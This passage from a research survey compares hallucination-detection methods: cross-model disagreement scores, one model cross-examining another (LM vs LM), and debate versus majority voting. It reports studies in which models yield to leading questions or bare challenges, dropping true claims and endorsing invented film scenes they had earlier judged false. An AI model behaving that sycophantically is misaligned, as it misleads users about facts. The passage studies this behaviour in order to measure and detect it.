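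Xue and colleagues tested whether a second model was needed by training a neural network to extract as much as it could from the target model's own repeated answers. Existing self-consistency methods came close to the network's performance. Adding Llama-3-70B as the checking model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, though part of this gain could be due to using more answers in total.

The savings from selective consultation were modest. To keep 95% of the gain, the method had to consult Llama-3-70B on 72% to 87% of the questions, depending on the data set. Consulting it on 40% to 49% kept 70% of the gain.

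One of their examples also shows a weakness in the rule. Asked who originally sang "Fool If You Think It's Over", Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks nine times out of ten and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Two of its answers, drawn at random with replacement, differ 18% of the time. Mixtral, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, named Rea all ten times, so an answer from Llama and one from Mixtral differ 90% of the time. Comparing the two models exposes the error, but a rule that accepts Llama's answer when its own answers differ less than, say, 20% of the time would skip that comparison.

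Errors like this are common in some settings. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that small models had given a probability of at least 95%. Self-consistency barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question that graduate students had collected for a course. On GPQA-diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the sets, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Such agreement is easier to reach when each question has only four options.

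Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied confident errors of this kind with equal budgets. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size. Their measure of model disagreement is the gap

gap = disagreement between models − disagreement within the target

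For the song, with Mixtral as the only other model, the gap is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. Adding the target's own disagreement of 0.18 to the gap gives 0.90 again, so the combined score is the average disagreement between the target's answers and the other models' answers. Across ten tasks, this score distinguished right from wrong answers better than self-consistency did. The advantage was clearest for questions with a single correct answer.

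Hamidieh and colleagues also found that the gap separated wrong from right answers best when the target was most self-consistent. They point out that this conflicts with Xue and colleagues' method, which saves queries by not consulting another model in those cases. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test a rule that consults other models only when the target's answers are consistent. Such a rule would make sense, because scattered answers are already suspect, but it would save few queries with a model like GPT-4.1, which answers most questions consistently.

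### Paraphrases, silence and weak checkers

Two answers can look different but agree. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" states the same fact as "no" to "Does 3691 have factors besides itself and one?" SAC3 therefore compares questions and answers together. Extra detail can also make answers seem to conflict. An answer that gives Lamport's full date of birth does not contradict one that gives only the year, and Finch-Zk's prompt allows "no" only for direct contradictions.

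Even with such instructions, judges differ in how readily they flag a conflict. Claude 4 Sonnet, judging all sentences in one query, caught 86% of the faulty responses in FELM, but about a third of the responses it flagged were sound. The default judge caught 53% and raised fewer false alarms. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

A checking model that refuses to answer causes a different problem, because SAC3 only classifies two answers as equivalent or not and has no separate category for refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 false claims that a senator from a given state had attended a given college. Rewording the question for GPT-3.5 caught 97% of them, while checking with Guanaco caught 46% and with Falcon 21%. They explain that Guanaco and Falcon often refused to answer for lack of information. The low figures suggest that these refusals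 seldom counted as conflicts. Counting them would have caught more false claims, but it would also have flagged true ones whenever a checking model refused to answer.

Finch-Zk avoids this choice by allowing a neutral verdict. If none of the ten fresh answers mentions a detail, it gives the sentence a score of 0.5 and labels it neutral. But its correction step treats neutral sentences as possible errors, along with contradicted ones, so it may rewrite a true statement merely because it is obscure.

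Weak checking models can also outvote a target that is right. Till and colleagues acknowledge that a single model with expertise in a niche subject will be outvoted if enough of the others give the same false answer. Xue and colleagues found a similar problem with selective consultation. When the checking model was weaker than the target, consulting it more often improved detection at first and then made it worse.

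One remedy is to give weak models less weight. SAC3 multiplies the second model's scores by a weight. A larger weight worked better on HotpotQA, where the second model outperformed GPT-3.5, and a smaller one worked better on Natural Questions, where GPT-3.5 was competitive. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) learns the weights of several judging models from examples with known answers, so less accurate models count for less. Neither method accounts for models that make the same mistakes.

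A user without a reference source may also lack labelled examples for learning the weights. Even well-chosen weights reflect a model's average performance, so they can suppress a weaker model's answer when it is right. In the song example, heavily discounting Mixtral's answer would have left Elkie Brooks as the answer.

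## How an examiner model questions a claim

In cross-examination, the examiner only has to find contradictions in the answers of the model that made the claim, the examinee, just as a lawyer who never visited the scene can notice that a witness's times contradict each other. This doesn't require a panel of models, where weaker members could outvote one that is right.

### What a contradiction proves

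Suppose a model gives 1941 as Leslie Lamport's year of birth and 1972 as the year of his doctorate. An examiner asks how old he was when he received it, and the model answers 25. The dates would make him 30 or 31, so at least one of the three statements is false. The contradiction doesn't show which one, because any two of them could be true together.

A model that knows one fact about an obscure chemist may have to guess at everything else about him, and a wrong guess can contradict the fact it had right. A contradiction is therefore evidence against the claim the examiner set out to check, but it doesn't prove the claim false. As with disagreement between models, the strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a contradiction is when the claim is false than when it is true.

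Consistent answers do not show that a claim is true. The Peterson interaction does not exist, but a model might still give consistent answers about it, saying that it involves an electron and a photon, is electromagnetic and plays no part in holding nuclei together.

An examiner model looks for contradictions by asking about details related to a claim. True statements never contradict one another, but a model that has invented one detail will contradict itself unless its answers about related details happen to match. For example, an examiner could ask the model that gave 7 as a factor of 3691 to divide 3691 by 7. The correct result, 527 with a remainder of 2, would contradict the claim even if the model always gave the same answer to the original question.

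### The procedure in LM vs LM

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) based a three-stage procedure on this expectation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the main example of one model examining another.

In the set-up stage, the examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. GPT-3's instructions are to imagine proving the claim wrong. ChatGPT's are more neutral: to verify the claim and keep asking questions until it is sure. A program passes the questions to the examinee one at a time, with a request to answer them "regarding your claim".

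The examiner then reads the answers and indicates whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, the examinee answers those too. This continues until the examiner has no more questions or the examination reaches five turns.

Finally, the examiner must call the claim correct or incorrect. If it uses neither word, the procedure counts the claim as rejected.

Both models see the earlier part of the exchange, unlike when the same question is asked in separate conversations. This lets the examiner follow up on a suspicious answer, but it also lets the examinee keep its later answers consistent with its original claim, even if that claim is false.

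In Cohen and colleagues' introductory example, the examinee has claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner first asks who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera is linked to marriage, and whether any other gods or goddesses are. The examinee now answers that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage. It adds that Zeus's wife is Hera, the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia are also linked to marriage. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus, and the examinee again describes him as the god of marriage. The examiner concludes that the claim is incorrect, because Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess.

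The question that exposed the error was the original question, so asking the examinee again in a new conversation might have exposed it too. The verdict also depends on the meaning of "god". The examiner took it to mean a male god, but if it can include goddesses, the answer about Hera supports the claim.

### The questions that examiners ask

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, 48 by GPT-3 and 48 by ChatGPT, to see how the examiners questioned claims. They chose equal numbers of successes and failures.

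| What the examiner does | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the claim back into a question | About 60% of examinations | "In which year was the first Fast and Furious film released?" |
| Repeats one of its own questions in other words | About half of examinations | Asks for the name of a film's screenwriter, then asks who gets the credit for writing it |
| Asks about something that must be true if the claim is | 70% of GPT-3's correct detections, 87.5% of ChatGPT's | For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*: "Is Ben Affleck known for directing any movies?" |
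| Breaks the claim into parts | About 75% of ChatGPT's examinations, 10% of GPT-3's | For the claim that Edmund is the second oldest of four children in a novel: asks for their birth order, their ages and who comes second |
| Asks for evidence | About 30% of examinations | Asks for documents showing that Bill Blake wrote the screenplay of *Cover Up* |

Much of this questioning just rephrases the same question, which SAC3 does without an examiner. Asking about the parts of a claim adds more, because a model may repeat that Edmund is the second oldest child but still list the children correctly, with Susan second. Cohen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was the better examiner because it asked such questions more often.

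Other questions may do little to test a claim. If the examiner asks whether Ben Affleck is known for directing films, a "yes" only weakly supports the claim that he directed *The Town*, because he is known for directing films either way. Asking for evidence helps even less, since the examinee has no documents to consult and can only write more text.

It is also unclear how much the questions affect the verdict. An examiner may reject a false claim because of information from its own training, whatever the examinee answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to determine whether the examiner uses the examination when it decides.

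### How well the method scored

The experiments used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each of four sets of factual questions. One was Natural Questions, which SAC3 also used. LAMA consists of statements with a missing fact to fill in, such as the location of a place. TriviaQA contains trivia, and PopQA asks for facts such as who wrote a given book, many of them about obscure subjects. Each answer became a claim for the examiner to accept or reject. Cohen and colleagues labelled the claims by matching them with the known answers, then manually reviewed the ones that didn't match.

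Cohen and colleagues tested three pairings: ChatGPT examining itself, GPT-3 examining itself, and ChatGPT examining the small open model LLaMA-7B. In the first two, the same model filled both roles under different prompts, which they call a cleaner test because neither side has more knowledge than the other. They also ran a version that examines each claim three times and rejects it if at least two of the examinations reject it.

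This three-run version produced the best results. With ChatGPT in both roles on PopQA, it had a precision of 87.0, a recall of 84.0 and an F1 of 85.4, all out of 100. The better of two simpler checks, a prompt to answer "I don't know" if unsure, had an F1 of 65.2. The other, asking the model whether it was sure of its claim, caught only 18% to 36% of ChatGPT's false claims across the four sets, compared with 76% to 84% for cross-examination.

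For GPT-3 and LLaMA, Cohen and colleagues added a check based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens and another that showed the model examples of questions it should decline. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, none of these checks compares repeated samples. An examination contains about seven questions, so three examinations need about as many answers as the 20 samples SelfCheckGPT drew. Without a comparison to repeated sampling, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the examiner's choice of questions and how much from collecting more answers.

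ChatGPT answered 45.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and LLaMA only 24.9%, so ChatGPT, the examiner, could often answer questions that LLaMA got wrong. Cohen and colleagues also did not test how well ChatGPT would have judged LLaMA's claims without questioning it first.

### What rejecting every claim would score

Flagging every claim gives a poor F1 when few claims are false, but a high one when most are. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes this trivial strategy for comparison. If a share q of the claims is false, its score is

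F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

On PopQA, 54.4% of ChatGPT's claims were false, so rejecting every claim would give an F1 of 1.088/1.544, or 70.5 out of 100. The figures in brackets below show this baseline for each pairing, next to the F1 of the three-run version.

| Examiner and examinee | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT | 80.8 (32.1) | 82.6 (37.1) | 79.1 (63.7) | 85.4 (70.5) |
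| GPT-3, GPT-3 | 79.3 (33.6) | 77.2 (41.0) | 78.0 (66.6) | 76.4 (71.9) |
| ChatGPT, LLaMA-7B | 78.1 (63.1) | 78.5 (68.1) | 78.7 (79.7) | 82.5 (85.8) |

Cross-examination is far ahead on LAMA and TriviaQA when the examinee is ChatGPT or GPT-3, which were right about three quarters of the time or more. Its lead is much smaller on PopQA, and for LLaMA it falls slightly behind on Natural Questions and PopQA. In all three pairings, all the simpler checks do worse on PopQA than rejecting everything, so a 20-point lead over them is less impressive than it sounds.

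Of course, nobody would use a check that rejects everything, because it leaves no claims to rely on. The F1 for false claims gives no credit for accepting true ones. Cohen and colleagues report separate scores for acceptance in an appendix, and these make a better case for the method. With ChatGPT on PopQA, the examiner accepted 85.0% of the true claims, and 81.7% of the claims it accepted were true. Per 1,000 claims, this works out as follows:

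| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 456 true claims | 388 | 68 |
| 544 false claims | 87 | 457 |

The examiner accepted 85% of true claims and 16% of false ones, so acceptance raised the chance that a claim was true from 46% to 82%. GPT-3 did worse as its own examiner, and nearly a third of the PopQA claims it accepted were false.

The appendix doesn't give these scores for LLaMA, but precision and recall are enough to calculate them. Of 1,000 PopQA claims, 751 were false. ChatGPT caught 581 of these and wrongly rejected 77 of the 249 true ones. It accepted the remaining 172 true claims and 170 false ones, so an accepted claim was about as likely to be false as true. This is still an improvement, since only a quarter of all LLaMA's claims were true.

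A more accurate examinee would create the opposite problem. If only one in ten claims were false and ChatGPT made both kinds of mistake as often as it did when examining itself on PopQA, about 62% of the claims it rejected would be true.

Cohen and colleagues also asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to give wrong answers on purpose. One claim placed Fontenay, which is in France, in Antarctica. As examiner, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of such claims, compared with 76% to 84% of its ordinary errors. A falsehood is probably easier to expose when the model knows the right answer. The test also contains no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would score 100%.

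### Missing verdicts and follow-up questions

When ChatGPT examined itself, 14.8% of the examinations ended without a clear verdict and so counted as rejections. ChatGPT rejected about 33 of every 100 claims, averaged over the four question sets, so roughly 45% of its rejections came from examinations in which it never called the claim incorrect. By the same calculation, the share is about 27% for GPT-3 and 20% for ChatGPT examining LLaMA.

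The rule still seems sensible, because an examiner that reaches no verdict is a warning sign even if it hasn't found a contradiction. Only about 5 of the 33 claims that ChatGPT rejected were true, so at least 10 of the 15 without a verdict must have been false, compared with 36% of all claims.

The evidence for follow-up questions is weaker than it first appears. To measure their value, Cohen and colleagues removed that stage and compared the scores. These are the F1 figures for GPT-3:

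| Version | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without follow-up questions | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One full examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three full examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

Cohen and colleagues compare the top row with the bottom one and report a large drop in recall, averaging 7.4 points (on Natural Questions, for instance, it falls from 78.0 to 68.3). Compared with one full examination, the average drop is only 1.4 points, and it comes from PopQA. On the other three sets, recall was slightly higher without follow-up questions.

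The paper does not specify whether the version without follow-ups also took a majority of three, which determines the right comparison. It probably did not, because the three examinations differ through freshly sampled follow-up questions, and without those they may not differ at all. If it did not, most of the 7.4 points came from repeating the examination and taking a vote. The pattern is similar when ChatGPT examines LLaMA, where the average gain is 1.1 points with one examination and 5.9 with three.

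### When the false answers fit together

The most common failure began with false answers from the examinee. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. The examinee gave at least one false answer in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about half of those where the examiner caught one. A false answer can expose a false claim if it conflicts with the claim, but makes the claim harder to catch if it agrees. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned a large set of wrong facts that are consistent with one another. The percentages come from small samples, since only 48 of the examinations were failures and some of those were rejections of true claims.

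Their main example is the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. ChatGPT, examining itself, asked how many faces, edges and vertices an octahedron has. The examinee replied that it has eight triangular faces, 12 edges and eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. The last three figures are consistent with each other, because eight vertices with three edges each make 24 edge ends, and 12 edges have 24 ends.

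A more careful examiner could still have caught the error. For any solid of this kind, Euler's formula requires that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equal 2, but these numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examinee also said that some vertices lie at the centre of each face. With eight faces, that would use up all eight vertices and leave none for the corners. The examiner noticed neither problem and accepted the claim, so its reasoning failed as well as the examinee's knowledge.

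Some true claims failed because GPT-3 later gave wrong answers that contradicted them. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it named Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. The examiner asked for proof, and GPT-3 replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer. The examiner then rejected the original claim. GPT-3 also correctly said that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the United States Capitol, but later called the figure the Statue of Liberty. The examiner again accepted the later answer over the original claim.

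In both cases the examiner found a real contradiction but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A contradiction is not a reason to prefer the later statement, and a model may also abandon a true claim only because someone pressures it. Overall, the examinee had given a false answer in about 45% of the examinations where the examiner rejected a true claim.

A correct verdict can also rest on a false answer. ChatGPT claimed that Lee Daniels produced the film *Precious*, which is true. Under questioning, it added that he won the Academy Award for Best Picture for it in 2010, but that award went to *The Hurt Locker*. The examiner missed the mistake and accepted the original claim. Its verdict on a claim therefore doesn't confirm the answers the examinee gave under questioning.

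The correct verdict on a claim can be debatable. ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon, an Irish songwriter, wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". Under questioning, it called him British and named two co-writers, and the examiner rejected the claim. Cohen and colleagues counted the rejection as an error in the first version of their paper, where they labelled the claim correct. In the published version they called the claim only partly correct and labelled it incorrect, so the rejection counted as a success.

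### Examiners since 2023

Later researchers have given the examiner more structure. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) checks whether a model's explanation of an answer agrees with what it says afterwards. The program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. It uses these to write yes-or-no questions, along with the answer a consistent model would give to each. A separate checker compares the expected answers with the actual ones. A model that is consistently wrong can still pass, but the expected answers define what counts as a contradiction, which *LM vs LM* leaves to the examiner's judgment.

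*PICon* (2026) questions models that play a person, and prompts the examiner to assume that the identity is invented. The examiner asks for increasingly specific names. If the character has a job, the questions move from the company to the job title, the manager, the office and the route to work. If the character has a degree, the examiner asks for the thesis title and the supervisor. Each answer may contradict an earlier one, and it also gives the examiner a name to look up. Without a reference source, the examiner can't check the names, so a consistent set of invented ones would pass.

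*Cross-Examination Framework*, by Raha, Christophe and colleagues, applies the idea to translations, summaries and clinical notes. Their program writes questions from both the original text and the generated one, then tries to answer each set from the other text to find omissions and contradictions. This keeps an examinee from inventing support for its claim, but it requires an original text for comparison.

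More direct evidence on whether questioning unsettles false answers comes from Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*. They used four open models, two from the Llama 3 series and two from Qwen3, and continued the conversation after each answer to a total of 20 turns. The follow-up questions came from a prepared collection, and no examiner gave a verdict. Instead, a small neural network read the model's internal state at each turn and estimated how likely the reply was to be false. The measure of instability, SpikeScore, is the largest sudden bend in this series of estimates:

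SpikeScore = max |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

where S(k) is the estimate at turn k. Three steady estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.1, while a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and back to 0.3 gives 1.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high when the conversation began with a false answer as when it began with a true one. The result held when Deng and colleagues trained the network on one kind of question and tested it on others.

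This supports the idea behind cross-examination in models newer than GPT-3, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the model's internals and examples with known answers, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does not have.

Long conversations can also lead to more errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), whose *HalluHard* test has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, describe unsupported claims as a problem that gets worse over several turns, as early errors lead to later ones. An examinee that has made a false claim may therefore make more false statements to fit it, as ChatGPT did with the octahedron.

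Larger models' errors are not necessarily easier to detect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, repeated in all 15 further samples. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed the same or rose slightly. A check based on variation between answers missed the repeated errors, and asking the model to judge its own answer did only somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

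Tan and colleagues did not test whether follow-up questions would expose these errors. The other later studies do not measure how often a current examiner reaches the right verdict on ordinary factual claims. The scores for the full procedure in *LM vs LM* still come from models that their developers replaced long ago.

A different model may make a better examiner because it often doesn't share the first model's errors. Among questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer and trained a small network on that model's internal state. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a network that read only Qwen's own state had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small model from the same series raised it to 0.836, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised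 it to 0.879. Much of this gain is due to size, since adding the large Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869.

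## Leading questions, pressure and debate between models

Questioning a model can change its answers as well as test them. GPT-3, for example, made a correct claim about Cristiano Ronaldo's transfer but changed its answer when questioned. How much an examiner can learn from an answer therefore depends on how they asked the question.

### Four ways to question a claim

A neutral question gives no hint about whether the claim is true. A leading question assumes something false. A bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", expresses doubt without a reason, while an argued objection gives one, which may be good or bad.

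Whether a question is neutral depends on the claim being checked. Asking which two particles the Peterson interaction involves is neutral about the particles, but it implies that the interaction exists.

All four kinds can make a model withdraw a true statement or elaborate on a false one. The made-up replies below show how.

| Kind of question | True claim: Leslie Lamport's doctorate is from Brandeis | Invented claim: the Peterson interaction involves an electron and a photon |
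|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Which university awarded Lamport's doctorate?" This time the model answers Berkeley. | "Does physics have a Peterson interaction?" The model answers yes and adds a definition. |
| Leading | "Why did Lamport choose Berkeley for his doctorate?" The model gives reasons. | "Which experiment confirmed the Peterson interaction?" The model names one. |
| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" The model apologises and changes its answer to Berkeley. | "Are you sure?" The model says yes and adds the name of a discoverer. |
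| Argued objection | "Berkeley lists him among its graduates." The model accepts this false statement. | "A photon has no charge, so it must be a proton." The model agrees and explains the new pair. |

With a neutral question, the errors come from the model's own uncertainty. The other three kinds of question add pressure from the user, and models often yield to it, which researchers call sycophancy.

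### Why a retraction is weaker evidence than a contradiction

Pressure can make a model give up true claims as well as false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a user repeats a neutral question, the model contradicts 60% of its false claims and 5% of its true ones. A false claim is then 12 times as likely to be contradicted as a true one. If half of the claims are false, a contradicted claim has a 92% chance of being false.

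Suppose the user challenges the model instead, and the challenge makes it withdraw 40% of the claims it would otherwise have repeated, at the same rate for true and false claims. In total, it will withdraw 76% of the false claims and 43% of the true ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.8, so a retraction raises the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 64%.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often GPT-4o changes its answer when given no reason to. On GPQA-diamond, the model changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, even though the instruction to reconsider added no information about the questions.

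In the same study, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, the copies were asked to reconsider without seeing each other's answers, and they changed 24% of their correct answers and 45% of their wrong ones. Wrong answers were thus about 1.9 times as likely to change, so if an answer had an even chance of being wrong, seeing it change would raise that chance to 66%. GPT-4o was already unsure about these questions, so the ratio could differ for claims it makes consistently.

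Models also differ in how easily they change their answers. In the same kind of test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. If a model changes most of its answers, its retraction of any one of them is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

An objection backed by a sound argument can reveal an error. But a user who can check the argument, for example by dividing 3691 by 7, doesn't need the model to retract its answer. If the user can't check the argument, a retraction may only show that it sounded convincing.

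### HAUNT: false scenes in films and novels

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to leading questions about 1,000 popular films. After friendly conversation about a film, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If the model didn't agree that there was one, the user insisted that there was an explicit reference. Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler by name, but the twelve models confirmed such a scene in 41% of films on average after the question and 53% after the user insisted.

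Insisting had a large effect on some models. Only 1.3% of the films mention a time machine, but GPT-4o confirmed a scene with one in 14.6% of all the films when the user first asked, and in 49.0% after the user insisted.

Asking two models the same leading question can therefore produce false agreement. DeepSeek Reasoner confirmed a Hitler reference in 77.3% of the films and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55.7%, so both confirmed one in at least 33%. Even if those films included every one with a real reference, both models confirmed a nonexistent reference in at least a fifth of all the films. These figures depend on another model, Mistral Large, which classified the replies and sometimes disagreed with human annotators.

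Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only 9.2% of the films, but a model that resists false suggestions may also reject true ones. It missed most of the films that do contain a reference, with a recall of 30%, and its precision was 37%.

For the main experiment, HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial), Dutta and colleagues added 1,000 novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. The experiment had three steps:

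1. Each of five models wrote two true and two false statements about every film and novel, for a total of 40,000 statements.
2. Each model then judged all the statements, including its own, as true or false, without seeing the labels. It could also answer "I don't know".
3. Finally, a user told each model about two favourite scenes, which were the two false statements that the same model had written in the first step.

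These are the results for films. The first two columns show how often a model's verdicts matched the labels, leaving out "I don't know" answers.

| Model | Its own statements | All models' statements | Accepted its own false scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | 94.8% | Very few |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 92.7% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 91.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 90.9% | 58.7% |
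| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 90.6% | 64.6% |

The models were almost equally good at judging statements when asked directly, but they differed greatly when the user treated a false scene as real. Grok and Gemini were less than a point apart across all the statements, yet Gemini accepted its own false scenes about five times as often as Grok did. Most of the scenes that Gemini and DeepSeek accepted were ones they had correctly judged false in the second step. DeepSeek, for instance, praised a made-up scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck.

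The results for novels were similar. Claude's verdicts matched 93.0% of the labels, and the other models' verdicts matched 88.9% to 90.3%. Gemini and DeepSeek again accepted many false scenes.

The second step also served as a cross-model check. The five models' verdicts on the films had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 for Hollywood films and 0.59 for Bollywood films, which the models probably know less well.

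The models themselves labelled the statements true or false, so some of the "false" ones may be accidentally true, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. A model would be right to accept such a statement in the third step. The study also didn't measure how often models accept one another's false scenes, because each model was tested only on its own. The effect may be smaller for well-documented subjects, since the models resisted similar suggestions about 162 of the most cited research papers.

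### Can a consistent answer survive misleading context?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they showed it a conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One of the questions asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had always named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the other models gave that name.

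Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 facts, they prepared about eight related questions, such as questions about the person's profession or workplace. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines accuracy on the original question with accuracy on the related ones:

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always answers the original question correctly and gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, its score is 0.68. The ordinary average for the related questions is 0.75, so the formula gives more weight to the question the model usually gets wrong.

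The researchers compared facts in the top and bottom 35% by this score, using only facts that each model had originally answered correctly every time. A small amount of misleading conversation lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 17.6% in the high-scoring group and 28.8% in the low-scoring group. The gap between the groups was also about 10 points in three other models. It did not shrink consistently as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series.

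When the other speakers all gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B was still right on 81% of the high-scoring facts and 62% of the low-scoring ones. Both figures are well above the 33.8% in the first experiment, so how much wrong answers from others lower accuracy depends heavily on the choice of questions and the set-up. Accuracy was also noticeably higher when one speaker gave the correct answer.

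Related questions therefore provide information that repeating the original question does not. However, the facts with high scores also tended to be better known and easier, which could explain part of their stability. Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer to every question, so a user without a reference source can only check whether the answers are consistent with each other, as an examiner does.

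In this study, asking Qwen3-30B to reconsider reduced its loss on the low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%, perhaps because the model could have answered correctly before the conversation misled it. This is another reason not to treat every changed answer as evidence that the earlier answer was wrong.

### Debate compared with voting

Models that discuss a question face both arguments and pressure from each other. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in 2023 and reported gains for GPT-3.5 in arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). Several models, or several copies of one model, first answer separately, then read each other's answers and may revise their own. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

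The final vote could produce these gains even without discussion. To separate the two effects, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. The vote scored higher and needed fewer answers. Over seven benchmarks, one Qwen model averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% after the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. A Llama model averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

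Qwen's result depends on arithmetic, where discussion lowered scores unusually far. Without that benchmark, the same debate averages 73.4% and the vote averages 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a model in which each participant treats the others' answers as votes. Suppose a participant gives Brandeis a weight of 6 and Berkeley a weight of 4, so it names Brandeis 60% of the time. It reads five answers and adds 1 to the weight of a university each time one names it. If all five participants have the same 60% preference, they will name Brandeis three times on average, for an expected probability of

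(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9/15 = 60%

In a particular debate, the probability might rise to 11/15 or fall to 6/15, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The argument assumes that participants count answers without judging the reasons behind them. If good arguments persuade more than bad ones, debate should improve accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the argument's result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions.

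Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting on 23 open models, using nine answers for each method. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, while voting used nine separate answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
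| Biographies of computer scientists | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

The biography figures are the share of checkable claims that a panel of other models judged correct. Part of the nine-point gap between debate and separate answers comes from the scoring, which pooled nine drafts in one case and three in the other. On the other tasks, debate did no better than voting, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the models read one another's answers.

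Using different models did not give debate an advantage either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate was about one point less accurate than a vote on separate answers from the same models. Only teams of all strong models gained from debate, by 0.4 points. The models tested were small open ones, so larger models might make better use of an argument.

*MADIAVE* (2025) found a clearer advantage for debate when it used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing implies but does not state. With ten model calls each, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and majority voting reached 86.7%. The evidence was spread over different media, which may have given the participants more to discuss.

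### Errors that discussion corrects and causes

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did only slightly better than voting on average, as many gains and losses cancelled out.

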